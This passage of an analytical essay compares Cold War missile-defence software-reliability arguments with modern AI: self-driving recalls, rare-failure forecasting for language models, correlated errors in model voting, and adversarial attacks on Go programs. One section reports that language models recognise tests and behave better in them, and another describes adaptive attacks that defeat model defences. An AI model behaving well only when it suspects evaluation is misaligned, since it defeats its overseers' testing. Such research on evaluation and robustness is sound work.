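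Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 cars that December. Cars that had stopped for a school bus, or were about to, could drive on while its lights were still flashing, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had already updated the software by then. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company believed its cars now did better than human drivers in this situation, but that Austin's school district had counted five more incidents in November. The district had counted 24 in all by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

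On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 cars to determine whether the fix had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. In one of them, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

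The software was not always the only cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin on 12 January. The car stopped for the bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Human drivers committed the vast majority of the thousands of violations that Austin's schools recorded that year, according to School Bus Fleet, though they also do most of the driving.

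This problem does not appear in Waymo's crash statistics for Austin, because a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone has not crashed. Waymo's cars had 84 per cent fewer injury crashes there than human drivers, and no serious ones.

The average crash rate might hardly change even if some of these incidents ended in a crash. Suppose a car comes across a stopped school bus once in 10,000 miles, wrongly passes one bus in ten, and seriously injures a child in one of every 1,000 such passes. This would add one serious crash per 100 million miles, raising Waymo's rate from about 0.01 to 0.02 per million miles. That is still 90 per cent below the human rate, although no school would accept a driver who wrongly passed one in ten of its stopped buses.

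Two more recalls in 2026 involved unusual situations. According to NHTSA, one was for software that might let a car slow down for standing water on a fast road and then drive into it, and the other was for cars that could enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed. Crash rates on ordinary streets would be a poor way to find either fault, and the second could not appear in Waymo's comparison because the comparison excludes freeways.

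Testers can look for such errors by measuring each type of situation separately, but they then need enough encounters of each type. Showing that a car wrongly passes at most one in 10,000 stopped school buses would take about 30,000 encounters without a mistake. Testers also have to know which situations to separate, as with the night images in the pedestrian detector's test.

### What an update does to old evidence

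According to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the recall covered software from the 20 August 2025 release until the 5 November release. This suggests that an update introduced the fault after the cars had driven more than 100 million miles.

Littlewood and Strigini had warned that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it might be than the old one. To trust the repaired program as much as the original, engineers need to be confident that this has not happened. The only way Littlewood and Strigini saw to get that confidence was to run the new version for a long time without a failure.

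Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases. It argues that researchers often do this when they study car safety, and that most of the miles are recent because the fleet has grown. Combining the miles is reasonable for judging whether the service has reduced injuries so far. The total is less convincing as evidence about next month's software because, strictly speaking, many different programs drove the 271 million miles.

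A single release provides much less evidence. In the autumn of 2025 Waymo's cars were driving about 2 million miles a week, so they would have covered about 22 million miles in the 11 weeks between the two releases. If they had no serious crashes in that time, the upper bound on the serious-crash rate would be $3/22 \approx 0.14$ per million miles, somewhat below the human rate of 0.21. If there were also no deaths, the upper bound on the death rate would be 13.6 per 100 million miles, more than 12 times the national rate.

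Engineers need not discard all their earlier evidence after an update. If they change a few lines of conventional code, they can often work out which parts of the program the change might affect and retest those. Retraining a network can change its response to any input, so they have less reason to assume that earlier results still apply. In this respect, the 1980s argument about the limits of testing is stronger for learned systems than for conventional ones. Waymo tests each new release in simulation and by other methods before using it, but simulation has the same limit here as it had for SDI.

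### One conversation in ten million

Language models have so many users that very rare failures happen every day. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 10 million, and people have a billion conversations with it each day, 100 of those will be dangerous. A developer who tests 1,000 conversations before release has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing one. Showing that the rate is no higher than one in 10 million would take 30 million conversations without a failure, and a person or program would have to judge each of them.

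In one way, though, language models are easier to test than most conventional programs. When a conventional program handles an input correctly, testers usually can't tell how close it came to failing. A language model picks each word at random, according to probabilities it calculates, so the same query can get a safe answer 9,999 times and a dangerous one the next time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance of the dangerous answer the query's elicitation probability. Testers can estimate it by repeating the query many times, or calculate the probability of one particular answer directly from the model. They can then rank queries by risk even if none has yet produced a bad answer.

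The method uses the riskiest queries in a small test to predict how risky the worst query will be in a much larger set. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that for large $n$

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k},$$

and estimate the constants $C$ and $k$ from the ten riskiest queries in the test. They chose this form partly because a branch of statistics called extreme value theory shows that the largest values in many kinds of data follow one of a few patterns. In the following made-up example, the number of zeros in the odds halves each time the number of queries rises tenfold.

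| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 in 100,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

A developer who tried each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly see nothing wrong. According to the forecast, a set of 100,000 queries will probably include one that gets a dangerous answer a tenth of the time.

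To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all designed to elicit instructions for making it. They made forecasts from small samples of these queries and compared the forecasts with the results for larger samples. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86 per cent of the time.

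Across all the sample sizes tested, this figure was 72 per cent, and the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries and not just the riskiest, gave forecasts that were too low 72 per cent of the time. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, but a smaller experiment that counted any answer containing a key word also gave good forecasts.

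This improves on waiting for failures, but it does not give a guarantee like the $3/n$ bound, because it depends on the riskiest queries continuing to follow the same pattern. Butler and Finelli had warned that a model of failures that works at moderate rates may not work at very low ones, where nobody can check it. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for sets of queries up to 1,000 times larger than the sample, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would be a factor of a million. They also assumed that test and real queries come from the same distribution, and noted that people trying to misuse a model may change their queries in response to its answers.

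### Models that recognise tests

A language model can behave differently in tests than in real use, even when the developer has copied real use closely, because it may recognise the test. Researchers at several AI companies and outside testing groups have found models writing in their reasoning that a situation looks like a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised this without writing it down. In some experiments, models misbehaved more often when researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to recognising a test, which suggests that recognition can affect behaviour.

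A program from the 1980s could behave differently in a test only if someone wrote code to detect the test, as Volkswagen later did to cheat emissions tests on its diesel cars. An inspector could in principle find that code. A language model can recognise tests without anyone programming it to do so. Some of the text it learned from is about testing AI, and artificial scenarios often contain clues, such as an implausibly convenient chance to break a rule.

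The effect on the statistics can be large. Suppose a model recognises a share $r$ of its tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other tests provide evidence about how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real, so the upper bound on its failure rate rises from $3/n$ to

$$\frac{3}{(1-r)\,n}.$$

If the model recognises 90 per cent of 30 million tests, the developer can rule out only failure rates above one in a million, rather than above one in 10 million. If it recognises all of them, the tests put no limit on the failure rate. The developer doesn't know the recognised share, $r$, exactly, because a model may recognise a test without showing it. The tests it fails to recognise may also not be typical of real use.

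The argument from testing is therefore stronger for language models than it was for conventional programs. Developers can reduce the problem by testing on real past conversations, which contain fewer clues that the model is being tested, and by monitoring the model in use. Monitoring provides a very large number of realistic cases, but it finds failures only after they happen, and only if the monitor detects them. Past conversations are least useful for testing the most serious risks. To test whether a model would sabotage a power station, for example, a developer has to invent the scenario, and the model may recognise that it isn't real.

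## Redundant versions that fail together: the Knight and Leveson experiment, and language models

It is much easier to show by testing that a program fails less than once in 1,000 runs than to show it fails less than once in a billion. Engineers therefore hoped to build very reliable systems out of several moderately reliable programs. In the late 1970s Algirdas Avizienis and Liming Chen of UCLA proposed N-version programming, in which several teams separately write the same program from one specification. All the versions run on the same input, and a voting program picks the majority answer.

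The teams have to write separate programs because copies of one program would all make the same mistakes. A spare computer helps when a part wears out, but not when both computers run the same faulty software on the same input. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023) give several examples in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*. The Ariane 5 rocket was lost after its two navigation units, which ran identical software, both shut down because a number was too large. In 2020, all three primary flight-control computers on an Airbus A330 failed almost simultaneously as it landed in Taipei. The crew braked by hand and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. The software had supported more than 8.7 million flights without this happening.

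Some people hoped that separate versions would help SDI. The Eastport group wanted to buy from several vendors. In *Making SDI Software Reliable Through Fault-Tolerant Techniques*, Grey (1987) discussed multiple versions as a way to reduce the number of bugs.

### The arithmetic of independent failures

The chance that versions A and B both fail on the same input is

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A),$$

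where the last term is the chance that B fails on an input that makes A fail. Suppose each version fails once in 1,000 runs. If their failures are independent, B is no more likely to fail when A does, and they fail together once in a million runs. But if B shares half of A's failures, they fail together once in 2,000 runs, which is only twice as good as using A alone.

"Fail-soft" software keeps working at a reduced level when parts of it fail. Parnas had seen it succeed only when component failures were unlikely and statistically independent, engineers could predict the likely failures from past experience, the system had spare capacity, and missing a deadline did no lasting harm. He wrote that SDI met none of these conditions.

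Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that engineers can't simply assume versions fail independently, and can't confirm it by testing when the required failure rate is extremely low. Checking that two versions fail together less than once in a billion hours would take as long as checking that a single program fails that rarely.

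### Twenty-seven versions of a missile-defence program

Knight and Leveson tested independence at higher failure rates in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a simple anti-missile program in Pascal from the same specification, with instructions not to discuss it with one another. The program had to take up to 100 radar echoes, check 15 geometrical conditions, and decide whether to launch an interceptor.

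Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same mistakes from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a carefully checked reference program. A version failed a test if any of its 241 outputs differed from the reference.

The individual versions were reliable. Six never failed, the average version failed about 700 times in the million tests, and the worst failed 9,656 times. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 of the tests, and eight failed together on two of those.

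Some failures would coincide by chance. If $p_i$ is the share of tests that version $i$ failed, and failures are independent, the chance that two or more versions fail a given test is

$$P_{\text{more}} = 1 - \prod_i (1-p_i) - \sum_i p_i \prod_{j \neq i}(1-p_j).$$

The second term is the chance that no version fails, and the third is the chance that exactly one does. For these 27 versions the formula predicts about 127 coincident failures in a million tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The standard deviation is about $\sqrt{127} \approx 11$, so the actual count was about 100 standard deviations above the prediction. Knight and Leveson needed a difference of only 2.33 standard deviations to reject independence at the 99 per cent confidence level.

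About half of the 45 faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact mathematics but sometimes gives the wrong answer when a computer rounds its results. More than one student also forgot one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. Programs from different universities also failed together, so shared teachers can't explain all the common failures.

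Programmers who never communicate can still write versions that fail together, if some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a random tenth of those and on nothing else. Each version then fails once in 1,000 runs. Two versions both fail on a hundredth of the hard inputs, or once in 10,000 runs, which is 100 times as often as if their failures were independent.

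### The dispute over the experiment

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, repeatedly criticised the experiment. They said the students had worked casually and tested too little, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their versions failed on 0.07 per cent of inputs, compared with 27 per cent in one of Kelly's experiments at UCLA, although Kelly may have chosen harder inputs. The students had also tested their own programs before the 200 acceptance tests.

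The critics pointed to a later UCLA project that had found only one identical pair among 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that the outcome of a vote depends on failures, and that different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA project had not tested whether failures were independent. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long, compared with six for the anti-missile program, which the critics took as a sign that it allowed more diversity. Knight and Leveson thought it allowed less, because much of the extra length told programmers which algorithms to use.

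Joseph also objected to how Knight and Leveson counted failures. If two of three versions give different wrong answers, no answer has a majority, so the system gives none, and he did not count that as a wrong result. Knight and Leveson replied that by this definition a program that always stops without giving an answer would be perfectly reliable. The better definition depends on the system. Swedish State Railways ran two versions of its signalling software in the Gothenburg area and turned the signals red if the versions disagreed, which is safe. But if an interceptor receives no launch decision, the warhead gets through.

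A NASA-led team settled much of the argument with 20 programs from four universities. Its three-version systems failed on 0.02 per cent of inputs, compared with 0.6 per cent for single versions, but like Knight and Leveson, the team rejected the assumption that versions fail independently. Knight and Kelly co-wrote the resulting paper, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991). The programs were still fairly small university projects, and Knight and Leveson had never claimed that their result must hold for every program or that voting was useless.

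### The same experiment with coding agents

Writing several versions of a program used to be expensive, but AI agents have made it cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to five agent systems running 23 language models. Each model wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed 200 acceptance tests.

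| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per million, one version | 702 | 387 |
| Tests on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Same, expected if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Average failures per million, vote of three | about 40 | 131 |
| Same, expected if independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |

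The last two rows are a better guide to independence than the counts of coincident failures. Voting cut the students' failures by a factor of about 17 and the agents' by a factor of only three, because many of the agents' programs failed on exactly the same inputs, even when different models had written them in different languages. The agents' 429 coincident failures may look closer to independence than the students' 1,255 because one very unreliable version accounts for about three-quarters of the 115 expected under independence.

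The most common mistake was in two conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than necessary. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), that circle has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 is big enough to contain them. None of the accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex agent failed, so any one of them would have done better than three-program votes did on average.

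This is one small program, and its specification has been public for decades, so the models may have seen solutions to it. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 programming problems and 12 models. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44 per cent of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, the figure was 24 per cent. Mixing programming languages or prompts helped much less than mixing models. Failures coincided most on unusual inputs, such as those of the maximum allowed size.

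### Shared mistakes in language models' answers

People also have language models vote on answers and check one another's work. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer, using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's and Stanford's Helm.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement when both are wrong | Expected from random guessing |
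| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Random guessing is a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. Two good models may also be counted as agreeing on an error when both are right and the answer key is wrong. These explanations don't fully account for why some pairs agree much more than others. Models from the same company, with the same basic architecture or of similar size, agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for the other factors. On Helm, coming from the same company was associated with about 2 percentage points more agreement, while a one-standard-deviation increase in both models' accuracy was associated with about 13 points more.

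Kim and colleagues found similar correlations when 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. They also showed that a model marking other models' answers overrates those less accurate than itself, because it counts the mistakes they share with it as correct.

Adding more voters does not remove shared errors. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, modelled each voter's judgement as partly its own and partly common to all the voters. If each voter is right with probability $p$, and the correlation between their underlying judgements is $\rho$, then even an unlimited number of voters gets a share

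$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

of cases wrong by majority vote, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. For openly available models from different families, the average correlation was about 0.6. With that value and voters who are right 80 per cent of the time, an unlimited committee is still wrong in about 14 per cent of cases. Three independent voters of the same quality would be wrong in only 10.4 per cent. Asking the same model repeatedly was almost useless, since the typical correlation between its answers was close to 1.

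Even this model may underestimate how often large groups fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 language models on 330 mathematics problems, and all of them got the same 17 wrong, so no vote among them could have chosen the right answer to those problems. That is 5.2 per cent of the problems, compared with the 2.3 per cent predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. Seventeen is a small number, though, and errors in the answer key could explain some of these failures.

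### Why independence is less plausible for models

Of the 26 students who told Knight and Leveson about their backgrounds, 12 already had degrees, in subjects as varied as mathematics, astronomy and biology. The students' work experience ranged from none to more than ten years. Language models have less varied training. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) lists several reasons why buying models from different companies is weak evidence of independence. The companies train on overlapping public text, so a common misunderstanding in that text can reach all of the models. They also use similar training methods, evaluate their models on the same tests, and sometimes build on the same base model or train one model on another's output.

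Training models on separate data would not guarantee that they fail independently. When Szegedy and colleagues trained two digit classifiers on different halves of the MNIST images, images altered to fool one often fooled the other. Better training may even make the remaining errors more alike, because it removes the mistakes peculiar to one model and leaves those on questions that are hard for all models.

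The argument about redundancy is therefore stronger for language models than it was for separately written programs. But Parnas's condition was stricter than necessary, since voting made the students' programs much more reliable even though they didn't fail independently. Engineers still can't trust a combined failure rate calculated by multiplying the individual rates.

### When voting helps

Voting works best when the models are about equally good and make different mistakes. In Chen's tests, combining three different models of similar quality beat combining three answers from the best single model by an average of 2.7 percentage points. But when the models differed in quality, the weaker ones often outvoted the strongest. Across 455 groups of three, the majority did worse than the group's best member by an average of 10 points on hard questions and 2 points on easier ones. *Do Large Language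 Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) similarly reports that a vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent of legal questions right, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best model, although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. When models were wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average.

Disagreement can also serve as a warning. The Airbus A310 ran two versions of the software that controlled its slats and flaps and disconnected the system if their results differed too much, since the crew could still fly and land safely without it. A hospital could send a case to a doctor whenever two models disagree. This catches only the mistakes that the models don't share, so a different kind of check may be more useful than a third model. For example, a program that recalculates a drug dose from the patient's weight is unlikely to repeat a language model's misreading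 of a medical article.

None of these methods helps when the specification is wrong. If the specification sends every stranger's message about something "free" to the spam folder, and five teams program that rule correctly, all five programs will vote to send the hospital's letter to spam.

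## Opponents who adapt: Soviet decoys, and attacks on Go programs

Knight and Leveson ran their 27 programs on random inputs, but an enemy picks inputs to cause failures. If a program fails on one input in 10,000 and an enemy finds that input, the enemy can use it every time, so the low failure rate gives no protection.

Parnas expected the SDI software to face a severe form of this problem. Because the enemy could change its weapons on the day of battle, he thought the software was likely to contain "subtle but fatal errors". He also doubted that anyone could watch objects in flight and reliably tell warheads from decoys, so he did not expect copying human experts to help the software do it.

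### Decoys and the 1988 assessment

A long-range missile releases its warheads above the atmosphere, where they coast for 20 to 30 minutes. With no air to slow it down, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. The atmosphere strips away light decoys only in about the last ten seconds before the warhead explodes, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025).

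The Office of Technology Assessment thought that by the time the United States had a substantial defence in place, the Soviets could probably deploy many decoys, as well as warheads disguised as decoys. If the defence could not tell warheads from decoys, it would soon run out of ammunition, and the ground-based interceptors would be "of doubtful utility".

One of its examples has no decoys, but adding them helps to show how much this matters. In the example, 2,000 warheads are heading for 1,000 targets, with one warhead aimed at each of 500 targets and three at each of the others. The defence has 1,000 interceptors that never miss. If it fires them at random, about 312 targets survive. If its software works out where each warhead is going and covers the targets facing a single warhead first, 666 survive. If every warhead also had nine perfect decoys flying beside it, protecting a target from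 one warhead would take ten interceptors, so the same 1,000 interceptors would save only about 100 targets.

SDI's researchers hoped to expose decoys by disturbing every object and measuring how it reacted. A push from a laser would move a light decoy more than a warhead. A beam of hydrogen atoms would make a heavy object give off measurable neutrons or gamma rays, but the method would need a hundred or more beam platforms in orbit and perhaps several hundred sensor satellites. Nobody had proved that any such method would work. The Office of Technology Assessment also found that very little SDI money had gone into building and testing decoys, although the programme needed them to judge its defences.

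The software would have had to do all this while the enemy attacked the satellites it depended on. The office wrote that no existing system had to run without human help while an enemy was trying to destroy it.

The public could not check most of the analysis behind these conclusions because the Defense Department refused to release the last three chapters, which dealt with countermeasures and attacks on the defence. The office complained that adversaries would learn nothing new from the chapters, and that withholding them stifled debate in the United States.

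The same assessment contains a good reply to the countermeasure argument. Neither the United States nor the Soviets could be certain whether the defence would work. The Soviets would have had only one chance to find out, in a nuclear war, so even a doubtful defence might have deterred them. The office allowed for exceptions: the Soviets might have had great confidence in a secret countermeasure, or a saboteur might have planted a bug in the software. It added that the United States would not want to base a major change of strategy on a defence it had little confidence in. The reply therefore works for the SDIO's modest goal of making an attacker unsure, but not for the reliable shield that Parnas had in mind.

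### Moving second

In general terms, the defender commits to a design, and the attacker then searches for the input on which it does worst. Mathematicians write this as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\; \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the defender's system, and $\theta$ is everything the defender chooses, such as the parameters of a network. Each case $x$ and its correct answer $y$ come from the distribution $P$. The attacker alters the case by $\delta$, chosen from the set $\Delta$ of possible alterations, and the loss $\ell$ measures how wrong the system's answer then is. The inner maximum means that the attacker knows $\theta$ and picks the most damaging alteration for each case. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average damage over all cases, and the outer minimum means that the defender picks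 the $\theta$ that minimizes this average. Ordinary training leaves out the inner maximum and gives little protection even against unintended shifts.

An invented example shows what the attacker gains by moving second. A program has to pick out warheads, and its designers can have the sensors measure temperature, movement, or both, though measuring both leaves less time for each and makes each measurement less accurate. The table gives the share of warheads that get through.

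| Sensors measure | Plain decoys | Heated decoys | Spinning decoys | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature | 5% | 90% | 5% | 90% |
| Movement | 10% | 10% | 80% | 80% |
| Both | 20% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Designers who test only against plain decoys will choose to measure temperature and expect to miss 5 per cent of warheads. The enemy will then heat its decoys, and 90 per cent of warheads will get through. Designers who solve the min-max problem will measure both and miss at most 40 per cent. If the enemy had to commit first and the designers knew its choice, they could limit misses to 10 per cent, so moving second raises the enemy's guaranteed share of missed warheads by 30 percentage points.

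Parnas complained that the SDI designers could not even draw up this table, because they did not know which decoys belonged in it, and so did not know $\Delta$ in the formula. Researchers who study image classifiers avoid this difficulty by fixing $\Delta$ themselves, usually by limiting how far each colour value may change. In a board game, the rules determine $\Delta$.

Even when $\Delta$ is known, there are usually too many possible alterations to calculate the inner maximum. Researchers have to search for it instead, and the worst input they find may not be the worst there is. A search that finds nothing may mean that the defence is good or that the search was poor.

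### Defences for image classifiers

Researchers often made this mistake with adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted for publication. Seven worked mainly by disrupting the attacker's calculations. An attacker normally uses the chain rule to find which way to change each pixel, but if the defender first rounds the pixel values, for instance, the chain rule gives no useful direction. The damaging images still existed, and Athalye and colleagues found them by working around such steps, for example with a smooth approximation to the rounding. They broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly.

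After that, more researchers tested their defences before publication against adaptive attacks, which are designed with a particular defence in mind. In 2020 Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues still got past all 13 of the recent defences they examined, although the inventors had tried adaptive attacks. In 2025 Milad Nasr and colleagues reported that adaptive attacks also defeated most of the published language-model defences they tested.

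### Beating KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested whether a system much better than people at its task is harder to fool. They studied KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a group of stones by surrounding it completely. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program improves on those suggestions by searching through possible continuations. It learned by playing against itself, which should have exposed weaknesses that an opponent could use.

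The researchers froze a copy of KataGo and trained a second network to beat it. The attacking program could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see that network's parameters. When it planned ahead, it used the frozen copy to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker started with random parameters and played first against earlier, weaker versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones that searched further.

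The attacking program first found a weakness in how KataGo passes. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the program led KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13 per cent as much computing as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues then wrote a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the attacking program lost all of its next 1,000 games.

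They repeated the training against the repaired version, and the attacking program found a more serious weakness. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the attack. The attacker builds a small group of stones, which KataGo surrounds with a ring of its own stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them, and the attacker captures all of it. KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

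With 4,096 search steps per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but the attacking program beat it in 97 per cent of 1,000 games. With 10 million steps, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. The attacking program loses to amateurs. Training it took about 14 per cent as much computing as training KataGo.

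### Defending KataGo

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began setting up a small share of its practice games, 0.08 per cent at first, with the attack already under way. The retrained KataGo beat the original attacking program almost every time. But when Wang and colleagues trained the attacking program further against the new version, the attacker won 47 per cent of games with a slightly different ring.

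Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested later versions of KataGo and two defences of their own. For the first defence, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the second, they trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that the weakness might come from its convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas. The table shows how often new attackers beat each version. The 27 per cent figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account published by the research group FAR.AI.

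| Version attacked | Search steps per move | Attacker's wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| Retrained KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Retrained KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Retrained KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| Retrained KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
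| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attacks in the table all use some form of the ring. After nine rounds, the defended program lost only a few per cent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. People find the new rings no harder to handle than the old ones, but what the program learned about one kind of ring did not reliably help it against the next.

Tseng and colleagues also found a different attack, which led the December 2023 version of KataGo into giving away two stones for no good reason. The attack won 91 per cent of games when KataGo used 512 search steps per move, still a superhuman level, but won less often when KataGo searched further.

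These results offer defenders some encouragement. Attackers generally won less often against retrained versions than against the original, and more search lowered their win rates further. One new attacker beat the nine-round version in 81 per cent of games at 512 search steps, but in only 4 per cent at 4,096. Training a program to resist any one known attack took little computing. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defender, so a faster way to find attacks might let developers train against far more of them. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks could eventually make a Go program safe. But the newest version of KataGo in their study dates from May 2024, and by then its developers had been working on the problem for well over a year.

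Wang and colleagues found two weaknesses in KataGo, which let us compare written and learned repairs to the same program. A single rule ended the losses from passing too early, because the researchers could specify exactly what KataGo should not do. Retraining on examples of the ring stopped those attacks but not variants of them. Written repairs can also fail, as one of PHP's did in 2026.

### Rehearsal

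The Soviets could have tested their own decoys, but they could not have fought practice battles against the SDI software. An attacker who can get a copy of a model can practise against it as often as needed. Attacks on Go programs give a rough idea of how much this practice helps. The program trained against KataGo won only 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had never practised against.

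Keeping a model secret may not protect it, because people can apply a weakness more flexibly than the attacking program did. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied records of that program's games and then used the ring without a computer's help. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a highly ranked KataGo program that someone else was running on a public server. Other players have used the ring to beat FineArt, a program that the Chinese company Tencent has never released. A weakness found in a public system can therefore work against a private one if developers trained both in similar ways.

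The Soviets also had to worry about their decoys failing, because they could try them only once. Someone attacking a language model can usually try again. If 1 per cent of attempts succeed and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The reply that the attacker can't be sure of success is therefore of little use to the model's developer.

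The developer has time to respond to attacks, which SDI's engineers would not have had. A company that runs a model on its own computers may notice 300 strange requests from one account, block the account and retrain the model. Attacks on KataGo were easier because the copy under attack never changed, and Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update while an attacker is still learning. These measures help little once a developer has published a model's parameters, since other people can then attack their own copies unobserved and keep using the old version.

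Parnas's argument about countermeasures is stronger for learned systems that an attacker can copy, because a computer can search for inputs that make them fail, and retraining often leaves similar weaknesses. It is weaker for a service such as a spam filter, where one successful attack does little harm and the company can respond within hours. It is unchanged for missile defence, because the first successful attack may destroy a city.

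### AI and missile defence in 2026

The United States is again planning a large missile defence, called Golden Dome, with interceptors in orbit. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, quote its manager, General Michael Guetlein, who expects to use more automation as a threat speeds up. They support the programme, but point out that in a large attack the system would have seconds to decide which apparent launches were decoys or debris. They also ask what would happen if an adversary learned what makes the system switch to automatic operation.

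In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that looks for commercial technology, asked companies for AI software that could combine radar, satellite and other data into an up-to-date picture of space and missile threats. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that the office wants results within five seconds of the data arriving and says existing tools have trouble telling closely spaced objects apart. AI may well improve on those tools, since learned systems are good at finding patterns in large amounts of data, but they would need examples of the enemy's decoys to learn from.

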